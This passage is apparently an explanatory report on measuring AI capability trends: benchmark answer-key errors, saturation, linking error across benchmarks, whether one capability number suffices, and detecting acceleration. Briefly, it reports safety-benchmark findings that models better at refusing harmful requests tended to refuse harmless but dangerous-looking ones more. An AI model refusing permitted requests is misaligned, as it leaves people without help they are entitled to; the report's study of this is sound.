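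This error affects every AI model on the benchmark in the same direction, unlike noise. It shrinks the gaps between strong models but mostly preserves their order.

FrontierMath had a much larger error rate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42% of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores rose across all models while the rankings stayed similar, as one would expect if the errors had limited every model's score. On the revised version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the three easier tiers and 88% on the hardest.

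The highest achievable score on the original easier tiers was about 57%. If the faulty problems were about as hard as the others, a model that could solve 87% of the sound problems would have scored about 50%. The benchmark would have looked half solved, in the range where scores are most informative, when it was close to saturation.

Small tests make the problem worse. Epoch AI scores AI models on the 41 hardest-tier problems that it keeps private, so 88% means 36 right answers. If the slope were 0.1, going from 20 right answers to 21 would raise an AI model's estimated capability by 1.0 point, while going from 36 to 37 would raise it by 2.5 points and from 39 to 40 by 7.2. One error in the answer key or one lucky answer could therefore shift a leading AI model's estimated capability by half a year of progress at the recent rate.

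### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks, many of them from reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They call a benchmark saturated when the top AI models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. To measure this, they take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ and calculate

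$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

The index $S$ is close to 1 when the gap among the top five is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which they label high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

These figures depend heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of questions rather than the number itself, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. A test with 400 questions counts as if it had 20. If the best AI model scores 95% on it and the fifth-best 91%, the saturation index is 0.78, which is high. If all 400 questions counted, the index would be 0.007, which falls in the lowest category. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the benchmarks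 stayed in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore more reliable than their finding that nearly half are saturated.

The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling. If the top models scored between 8% and 12% on the same 400-question test, the index would be 0.84, even though the best model would miss 88% of the questions. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. So the 29 benchmarks don't clearly separate the leading AI models, but they aren't necessarily nearly solved.

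Age seems to matter less than one might expect. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years, and the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, though this is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four benchmarks had private questions. Stronger AI models have appeared since the study's sources were published, so the overall share of highly saturated benchmarks is probably higher now.

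A benchmark that the best AI models have saturated can still separate weaker ones. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the Llama 2 versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 17%, 34% and 70%. Estimating a capability curve that starts in 2023 requires those scores, even though GSM8K is now useless for comparing new releases.

### Benchmarks that are still too hard

Scores near zero are as uninformative as scores near 100%. With a slope of 0.1, the difference between 1% and 3% corresponds to 11 capability points, but a few lucky guesses could account for it.

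When every score on a new benchmark is that low, its estimated difficulty depends heavily on a slope that nobody knows yet, so Ho and colleagues show much wider error bars for the newest benchmarks than for older ones.

They also suspect that their fit overstates these difficulties, and undiscovered errors in benchmark problems may be another reason. In Epoch AI's 2025 data for FrontierMath's easier tiers, most AI models scored 10% or less, and GPT-5 scored highest, at 27%. If all the problems were sound, a slope of 0.1 would put the benchmark's difficulty about 10 points above GPT-5's capability. But if errors limited the achievable score to 57%, GPT-5 had solved nearly half of the sound problems, and the difficulty was only about one point above its capability. The errors would then have made the benchmark look about 9 points too hard.

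A poor harness in the early tests can have the same effect, and fixing it later will look like a sudden advance in capability. Forecasts of when AI will solve a new benchmark are therefore least reliable while every score is still close to zero.

### How error builds up along a chain

No single benchmark gives informative scores for both the AI models of early 2023 and those of 2026, so comparisons between them depend on links between benchmarks, some of which are weak. For example, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock AIME. If both benchmarks had a slope of 0.1 and a $\sigma_b$ of 0.05, these scores would locate one benchmark relative to the other with an error of 10.7 points. An AI model that scored 75% on one benchmark and 25% on another would link them with an error of 3.3 points. Matching that error would take about 11 AI models with scores like GPT-4's.

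Examiners have studied how such errors accumulate, because they need to compare candidates who took different versions of an exam in different years. Guo (2010), in *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings*, found that after many links the accumulated error can be substantial compared with the measurement error in the scores.

In *Equating Test Scores with Different Linkage Plans Using IRT Observed-Score Equating*, Wiberg compared four ways of linking the newest of four versions of a Swedish college admissions test to the oldest. One plan linked them directly, two went through one intermediate version, and the last went through both. With the real data, the plans gave similar results, probably because the scores had similar distributions each time. In simulations where candidates' ability and question difficulty varied, the direct link always had the smallest error and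 the longest chain had the largest. Standard guidance for examiners is to use as few links as possible.

That advice doesn't carry over directly to AI. Successive groups of exam candidates are similar enough in ability to answer the same linking questions, but AI models released a few years apart may have no useful test in common. Suppose an old model and a new one are 59 capability points apart. An analyst could compare them on one benchmark, or on a chain of benchmarks joined by models of intermediate capability. The table uses the ECI's noise assumption, with a slope of 0.1 and a $\sigma_b$ of 0.05 for every benchmark.

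| Benchmarks in the chain | Scores of the two AI models on each benchmark | Error in the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% and 95% | 6.5 points |
| 2 | 19% and 81% | 5.1 points |
| 3 | 27% and 73% | 5.5 points |

Two links are better than one here because their scores are further from the floor and ceiling. A third link adds more error than it removes. Under constant noise, the direct comparison would be much worse, with an error of 14.9 points. Three links would then be slightly better than two.

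The table assumes that errors in different links are independent, so they partly cancel. Four links with independent errors of 2 points each would have a combined error of about 4 points. If each link instead made newer AI models look 2 points too capable, perhaps because questions had leaked, the combined error would be 8 points.

The real network has many parallel paths, so it is sturdier than a single chain. An analyst can strengthen it further by running a new benchmark on older AI models that still score well above zero, and by keeping some shallow benchmarks that cover a wide range.

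### Why published intervals widen

Epoch AI's ECI estimates from 1 September 2026 show how uncertainty varies along the scale.

| AI model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | April 2023 | 54.3 | 32.6 to 71.8 | 39.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | none (anchor) | — |
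| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none (anchor) | — |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |

The intervals are narrow between the anchors and widen outside them in both directions. Accumulated linking error probably explains part of this, but the choice of anchors does too. The anchors set the size of a point, so any error in the measured gap between them stretches or shrinks the whole scale. A 10% error in that gap would move Claude Fable 5, which is 12.5 points above GPT-5, by about 1.25 points. It would move LLaMA-7B, which is 34 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 3.4 points.

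If the anchors were two 2026 AI models, the narrowest intervals would probably be among recent releases, even with no new test results. But intervals are also wider near one anchor than near the other. GPT-4o is only 1.2 points below the older anchor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet its interval is 6.5 points wide, nearly three times the width of GPT-5.1's. This suggests that scores around the older anchor are less informative.

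A model can fall between the anchors and still have an imprecise estimate. Qwen3-Max is between them at 143.8, but its interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8, probably because it has few informative scores. The upper end would put it above GPT-5.2, whose central estimate is more than nine points higher than Qwen3-Max's.

### Whether a fit can rescue near-perfect scores

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues argue in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) that item response models can distinguish AI models even when their raw scores cluster at the ceiling. One of their six benchmarks, Anthropic Red Team, consists of 1,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Of the 77 AI models tested, 67 replied safely more than 95% of the time. The fitted item response model's ability estimates for those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, so AI models with raw scores of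 95.7% and 99.9% could be nearly five units apart.

The logistic curve always stretches scores near the ceiling, so a wide spread after the fit isn't evidence of extra information. On 1,000 conversations, a score of 95.7% means 43 unsafe replies and 99.9% means one. That difference is far too large to be chance, but the raw scores already show it. An AI model with three unsafe replies is much harder to separate from a model with one, since a difference of two could easily be luck, but in log-odds they are as far apart as scores of 50% and 75%.

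An item response model can give more weight to the questions that best separate safe AI models from unsafe ones, so two AI models with the same number of unsafe replies could get different ability estimates. The weighting changed little overall here, as the rank correlation between ability and raw score was at least 0.97 on every benchmark. But that correlation covers all the AI models, so there could still be some reordering among the safest.

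A better test would check whether the ability estimates predict behaviour on harder prompts more accurately than the raw scores do. Spagliardi and colleagues use the raw score on the full benchmark as their standard, so their comparison can't show that another measure is better. They consider validation across benchmarks ill-posed because the tests cover different kinds of harm. Their results are stronger evidence that choosing questions adaptively saves money. This method reproduced the rankings with a correlation above 0.90 while using at least 80% fewer questions on every benchmark where that accuracy was attainable.

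### What solved answers reveal

Two AI models may both solve a problem, one directly and the other after several false starts. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to detect such differences in transcripts, the full records of how an AI model reached its answers. The researchers simulated saturation with benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they labelled a question saturated if the three strongest AI models from the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. They used only transcripts of correct answers to those questions to predict how well newer AI models would do on the remaining, harder ones.

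The best method used an AI judge to compare pairs of transcripts. Across 16 AI models from late 2025 and early 2026, its average squared error was 0.26, which was 5.3 times lower than the baseline's. The other methods scored transcripts one at a time, used simple features such as length, or converted the text into numerical summaries. They had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was significantly better than the baseline.

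However, the baseline was weak because it assumed no progress, predicting that every new AI model would have the average capability of the older ones. Its squared error was about 1.4. If the new models were on average one unit better than the older ones, that difference alone would account for 1.0 of the error. A forecaster who knew the usual rate of progress could remove most of that part without reading any transcripts, leaving an error of about 0.4. The judge would still be more accurate, but by much less than a factor of five. Comparing the judge with a simple trend forecast would show how much the transcripts improve the predictions.

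Access to the AI models' reasoning is another difficulty. Hiding it from the judge raised the judge's error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. Many developers of closed AI models don't release this reasoning, so the researchers mainly used AI models with public weights. Outside evaluators might be unable to apply the method to the AI models for which saturation matters most.

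The method also failed in some earlier periods. In mathematics and science, the judge did no better than the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which solved problems in a new way. An analyst could still add transcript-based estimates to a pooled curve as one more noisy measurement, but the estimates would have the same errors for every AI model of a new type. Harder questions would have measured the improvement more directly.

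## One capability or several

The ECI describes each AI model with a single number, $C_m$. It assumes that an AI model ahead of another on coding tests is also ahead on tests of mathematics and vision, apart from noise. If that is wrong, an AI model's estimated capability depends partly on which tests it took. This is a particular problem when estimating trends, because the kinds of tests in use change from year to year.

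### When new benchmarks test new skills

Suppose AI has two separate skills, and knowledge improves steadily by 3 points a year while coding improves steadily by 9. The benchmarks from the first three years test only knowledge, and the later ones test only coding. The AI model from year 3 has scores on both kinds, so an analyst uses it to link them.

| Year | Knowledge | Coding | Index from the available benchmarks | Index with equal weight on both skills |
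|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 103 | 109 | 103 | 106 |
| 3 | 106 | 118 | 106 | 112 |
| 4 | 109 | 127 | 115 | 118 |
| 5 | 112 | 136 | 124 | 124 |

The index from the available benchmarks rises by 3 points a year until year 3 and by 9 points a year after that. The rate of progress seems to triple, although neither skill improved any faster than before. If the coding tests had come first, progress would have seemed to slow down. Neither mistake would show up as a poor fit, because a single number per AI model reproduces all the scores.

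The real mix of benchmarks changes over time. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, so its newer ones tend to reflect what people currently want AI to do. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suited the reasoning models of the time. This would have weighted the index towards those models' strengths and exaggerated their progress.

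A benchmark that tests a fast-improving skill should have a steep slope, since its scores rise a lot while the general index rises only a little. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard would also have a steep slope, whatever skill it tested.

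Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. When it used this index to assess Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have raised or lowered the estimate. The index's error bars come from 100 refits, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks. They measure how much the result depends on individual benchmarks but not on the overall mix, because if most of the benchmarks tested coding, most of those in each random sample would almost always test coding too.

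### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the AI models they share. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as its rank on another coding benchmark. But some pairs of benchmarks may have shared only five models, and with five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

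Principal component analysis summarises many correlations at once. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between AI models as possible, then a second sum, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of the rest. If every pair of $K$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, the first component's share of the variation is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

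*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 AI model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks in an Artificial Analysis table. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, for which the formula gives the first component 81% of the variation. Its actual share was 79.4%. Random data of the same size would very rarely produce a first component that large, but would often produce a larger second component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one dominant factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 AI models and 10 benchmarks. Its scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so the two results aren't independent. But Artificial Analysis tests every AI model with the same harness, so differences between evaluators can't explain the pattern.

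Scores on different benchmarks are correlated partly because newer AI models are better than older ones at almost everything. Scores from models released over several years would therefore be correlated even if the skills tested had nothing else in common. If release date explained 60% of the variation in scores on each of two benchmarks, that alone would give them a correlation of 0.6. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, estimates that release date explains between 47% and 72% of the variation, depending on the benchmark.

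When Krakauer removed the time trend from the scores of 19 AI models on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. A similar adjustment by Zhu lowered the leading factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the 95% interval for the change ran from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. AI models of the same age therefore still tend to be strong on all benchmarks or weak on all of them, but the raw correlations overstate this tendency.

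These correlations don't show why the skills go together. Greg Burnham describes two possibilities in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on all tasks, so an AI model that improves at one improves at the rest. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world the index would stop being a good summary if developers began to neglect some abilities.

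Model size could also produce a common factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor among open AI models mostly reflects how many parameters they have. In Kearns's statistical model, size can influence several capabilities, and those capabilities determine the scores, along with measurement error. The dominant factor then disappears, and the estimated capabilities predict scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than those from earlier methods based on scaling laws. A single index can still be useful for a trend, since growth in size was one cause of progress, but an index that mostly tracks size could miss progress from better training.

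### Claudiness

Burnham analyzed the data behind the ECI, using only benchmarks created since 2023 and AI models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark shown had a positive weight. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights on tests in which AI models act as office workers, operate computers or play the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics.

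The five AI models with the highest values on the second component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Burnham therefore calls the component "Claudiness" and treats it as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models hadn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

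The method may have exaggerated the effect. Many scores were missing, and Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar AI models. If the models most similar to a Claude model were other Claude models, filling the gaps this way would have made the family look more distinctive than its real scores did.

Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern without filling any gaps in the data. Their single-number fit underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They consider this weak evidence that the developers had different priorities. These were exceptions, since the fit explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

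The pattern has partly persisted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models still do better on software benchmarks than their general ECI implies. In mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general ECI, a smaller gap than earlier Claude models had. Because Epoch AI rescales each subject's index to match the general one, these comparisons can show which models are unusually good at mathematics, but not whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software.

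### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that AI models are becoming more specialised. The evidence is the share of variation in scores that the first component captured in successive periods, across four older benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the coding test HumanEval).

| Period | AI models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
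| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last figure is very weak evidence. With only four AI models and four benchmarks, the first component would capture roughly 60% of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The fall from 92% to 80% is based on slightly more data, but saturation could have contributed to it. As models approach the maximum on GSM8K and MMLU, more of the remaining variation is noise, so the correlations fall even if the models' abilities are still just as closely related.

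Krakauer also subtracts the first component from five benchmarks and correlates the remainders. The ten correlations average −0.24, and seven are negative, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But the subtraction alone would produce an expected average of −1/4. Because the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, each AI model's five remainders must add up to about zero, so if one is above zero, the others must be below zero on average.

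The grouping of the benchmarks is better evidence. After the subtraction, the correlation is still 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, but it is −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Hard reasoning and routine problem-solving may therefore be partly separate skills, although this is based on only 19 AI models.

Zhu tested more directly whether one number is enough by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11, summarised either as a single average or as three factors. On four benchmarks that imitate paid work or tool use, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. The three factors also did better on seven of the other eight benchmarks. The single average did better with prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods fitted the first four benchmarks less well. So there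 is probably more than one capability, but the additional ones improve predictions only a little.

### Several capabilities in one equation

A multidimensional item response model gives each AI model several capabilities and each benchmark a separate weight on each of them. With four capabilities and a guessing floor $c_b$, the expected score is

$$c_b + (1-c_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,C_{mk} - d_b\Big)$$

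where $C_{mk}$ is AI model $m$'s capability $k$, $a_{bk}$ is how much benchmark $b$ depends on it, and $d_b$ is the level that the weighted sum has to reach for a score halfway between the floor and 100%.

Suppose AI model X has a coding capability of 2 and a mathematics capability of 0, and model Y has the reverse. On a test with no guessing, a coding weight of 1, a mathematics weight of 0.2 and a $d_b$ of 1, X should score 73% and Y 35%. On a test with the weights swapped, X should score 35% and Y 73%. Fitting a single capability number per model to both tests would give X and Y the same capability and predict about 54% for each model on each test.

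The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used an equation of this form in its 2026 rebuild of the ECI to put people and AI models on the same scale. Most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on GPQA, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single ranking can fit both. The Policy Lab added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each.

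| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best AI models compared with people, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Chemistry, biology and GPQA questions, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
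| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | Unknown |

The result for science partly reflects how much these tests depend on recall across a whole field. The skilled generalists scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, which is below chance. People appear to be ahead on the last axis, but nobody had run its defining benchmarks on AI models released after mid-2024.

Only 6% of the cells in the Policy Lab's table contain a score. The average test-taker has about six scores, and the fit has to estimate four capabilities from them. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different axes. The Policy Lab therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, in addition to assuming progress within each family of AI models. All ten runs then produced the same axes, but four still reached a second solution that fits the scores equally well.

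The second solution puts the groups of people lower on Agentic Capabilities and higher on Fluid Intelligence. The best AI models' scores barely change, but the shift in the human groups leaves the models below average people in fluid intelligence and close to passing every group at agentic work. A run can get stuck near whichever solution it reaches first, so the six-to-four split between runs doesn't mean that the first solution has a 60% chance of being right. More scores for people on agentic tasks would help decide between the two solutions.

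The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than the one-axis version. But the one-axis version had to fit people and AI models together, which is where a single number works worst, so the comparison doesn't show that AI models alone need four axes.

### Why the names of the axes are a choice

Several sets of axes can predict exactly the same scores. Suppose a benchmark depends on coding with a weight of 0.8 and on mathematics with a weight of 0.2. An analyst could instead describe each AI model by its general level $G$, the average of its two capabilities, and its tilt $T$, half the difference between them. Coding is then $G + T$ and mathematics is $G - T$, so

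$$0.8\,(G+T) + 0.2\,(G-T) = G + 0.6\,T$$

An AI model with 4 in coding and 2 in mathematics can also be described as having a general level of 3 and a tilt of 1 towards coding. The first description uses two specific skills, while the second uses a general capability and a leaning towards one subject, much like Burnham's general capability and Claudiness. Both give a weighted sum of 3.6 and therefore the same predicted score, so we can't tell from the scores which description is right. Statisticians call such a change of axes a rotation.

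Principal component analysis chooses the axes by requiring the first to capture as much variation as possible. The Policy Lab instead required every weight to be positive, which excludes the second description here, since a mathematics test would have a negative weight on tilt. Its assumptions about people and families of AI models narrowed the choice further. These rules determine the axes, but people still have to name them. Two of the three benchmarks that define Fluid Intelligence are versions of ARC-AGI and the third, VPCT, also uses images, so "visual puzzles" would be just as accurate a name. That name would also make news of AI models overtaking average people less striking.

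### Rating the questions instead

Another approach is to define the capabilities before looking at any scores. The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis depends too much on which AI models and tests it includes. If all the AI models of a generation have a skill, or none do, that skill explains none of the differences between them and doesn't appear as a factor. The team thinks this helps explain why different studies have found one, two or three factors.

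ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", scores AI models on 18 predefined abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. An AI model rates each question from 0 to 5 on how much of each ability it requires, using written descriptions of the levels. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) applied this method to 16,108 questions. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an AI model's score for an ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. An AI model that answers 80% of level-3 questions correctly and 20% of level-4 questions would score about 3.5. Unlike ECI values, these scores don't change when other AI models are added, because the levels come from the written descriptions.

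The ratings also help to predict results. The ADeLe Team reports how often its method gives a higher chance of success to a question that an AI model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. For GPT-4o, the method scored 88% on new questions from familiar tasks and 85% on unfamiliar tasks. For OpenAI's reasoning model o1, it scored 85% and 81%.

ADeLe's levels stop at 5, so the scores of AI models that can do most level-5 questions are extrapolations. The first version covers only text, and its developers say that it needs updating for the more powerful AI models and agents released since. Replacing the AI model that rates the questions could also change the levels, even if the questions stay the same. Anyone who wants a single trend still has to decide how to weight the 18 abilities. Even so, an analyst could use the ratings to check whether newer benchmarks require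 more of some abilities and less of others, a change that can distort a pooled index.

### When one number is enough

A single number works well when the differences it measures are much larger than the differences between an AI model's skills. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, an AI model whose mathematics is 5 points above its general level is about four months ahead in that skill. This gap hardly matters over three years, in which the frontier would rise by 42 points, but it matters a great deal when comparing two AI models released in the same month or asking whether progress was faster this year than last.

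The skills also have to improve together. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, one factor explained 47% of the variation across eight safety benchmarks, and three explained 77%. AI models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked dangerous, with correlations as low as −0.77. An average of the two scores could stay flat while AI models became much more cautious. Capability benchmarks have no trade-off that strong, but a developer that neglected mathematics to concentrate on coding could create a weaker one.

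An analyst can test whether a trend depends on the mix by leaving out one kind of benchmark at a time and refitting the trend to the rest. Anthropic did this with families of benchmarks and found that its estimated change in the rate of progress was relatively stable. A stricter test would keep the weight of each subject constant. In the invented example, that would replace the apparent tripling with a steady 6 points a year. But evaluators would have to test every subject every year, including skills that were no longer popular to test.

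## Reading the trend: has progress sped up?

A rate of progress is the slope of a line through capability estimates. To draw the line, an analyst must choose which AI models to include and what shape the line can take. Even if equal steps on the scale do mean equal progress, these choices strongly affect whether progress seems to have sped up. They hardly affect the conclusion that AI has improved a great deal.

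### Which AI models count as the frontier

Most analyses use a running maximum, in which an AI model counts as part of the frontier if its estimated capability is higher than that of every earlier release. This rule favours models whose capability was overestimated. Suppose five models released in the same month all have a capability of 150, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest estimate will on average be 152.3. With 20 such models, it will be 153.7. If the number of such models grew from five to 20 over two years, the frontier would appear to gain 0.7 points a year without any real improvement.

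That bias is small compared with the measured rates, and smaller still when one AI model is clearly ahead. But it can determine which AI models are on the line. In the ECI values that Epoch AI used in September 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are all between 161.1 and 162.5, with 90% intervals about six points wide. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 count as frontier AI models because they came out before the other two. A record estimate that is too high by chance also hides later progress, because better AI models don't count until one of them beats it.

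Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four ways of choosing the data points. One uses the AI models that set records. Another uses the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whatever their scores, which avoids the bias towards lucky estimates but includes some models that were behind the frontier. The other two use a value for every day, either keeping the last record until the next one or drawing a straight line between records. The straight line prevents a period with many releases from looking like a period of fast progress. Epoch AI's main conclusions were the same with all four methods.

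### Errors that move together

A single fit estimates all the AI models and benchmarks jointly, so the errors in its capability estimates can be correlated. This can make a trend more certain. Suppose two AI models released two years apart each have a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the rate of improvement has a standard error of 1.4 points a year. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both AI models did well on a benchmark of uncertain difficulty, the standard error of the rate falls to about 0.6 points a year.

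Shared errors can also create a false speed-up. If the estimated link between old and new benchmarks is off by 3 points, the estimates for all the newer AI models may be 3 points too high relative to the older ones. Adding more AI models to either group doesn't average out this error. An ordinary regression assumes independent errors, so it would give a narrow interval around the wrong slope.

For its September 2026 trends, Epoch AI refitted the line to each of 500 resampled versions of the ECI and used the spread of the slopes as the interval for the rate of progress. This interval reflects the shared errors, except those that are the same in every version, such as errors caused by a gradual improvement in everyone's harnesses.

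### Fitting the trend afterwards or building it in

Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI both fit the trend after estimating capabilities, so no assumption about progress affects their estimates. But fitting a simple line treats each estimate as equally reliable. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-4's 90% interval is 9.3 points wide and GPT-4.5's is 4.5 points wide, but both models count equally in the central trend.

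A statistical model that includes the trend gives more weight to precise estimates, and the slope's margin of error reflects all the uncertainty in the estimates. It can also treat the frontier as the upper edge of a distribution, so that one lucky estimate matters less. But, like the combined equation, it pulls the estimates for new AI models towards the assumed trend. Suppose progress doubles from 14 points a year to 28. A year later, the scores of a new AI model suggest a gain of 28 points, while the old trend predicts 14. If the scores and the trend are equally reliable, the combined estimate is 21 points, and the doubling looks like a 1.5-fold speed-up.

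Letting the slope change reduces this problem. But when only a few AI models have come out since the change, the result depends on how likely the analyst thought a change was beforehand. Fitting the trend separately afterwards is therefore a useful check. If the separate fit shows a speed-up that the joint fit doesn't, the joint fit's assumed trend may be smoothing out a real change, or a few noisy estimates may be distorting the separate fit.

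### A bend in spring 2024

Ho and colleagues estimated a single frontier rate of 0.55 units a year. To check whether the rate had changed, they also fitted a line with one bend and let the data determine its date. They counted a doubling as detected if the slope after the bend was at least twice the slope before it. The bend came in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a 1.95-fold speed-up that fell just short of their threshold.

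These rates are easier to compare on the ECI's scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.84 units apart in Ho and colleagues' estimates, so one unit is roughly 24 points. The overall rate is then about 13 points a year, with a rate of about 8 before the bend and about 16 after it.

Ho and colleagues tested the detector on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if progress sped up for every AI model. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, while the size of the speed-up made little difference.

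The detector also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with no speed-up, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. One reason is probably that the date of the speed-up isn't fixed in advance. With many possible dates, a few high estimates near the end of a noisy straight trend can make the slope look steeper after one of them.

A 38% false-alarm rate makes an alarm hard to interpret. Suppose the pace of progress doubles in 20 out of 100 histories, and the detector catches all 20. It would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so only about 40% of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector to decide when to investigate further. They assumed in their simulations that benchmark difficulty rose steadily, so the results don't show how often a change in the benchmarks would trigger an alarm.

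Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on data from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose 8 April 2024. The rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a 1.85-fold speed-up with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the bent line did better than a straight one about 80% or 90% of the time, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the bent line's extra parameters.

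The agreement with Ho and colleagues gives some support to the method of fitting the line, but it isn't independent evidence of a speed-up, since both analyses use Epoch AI's benchmark data. Comparing a bent line with a straight one also can't show whether progress changed suddenly, because gradual acceleration might fit the data just as well.

### Separate lines for reasoning models

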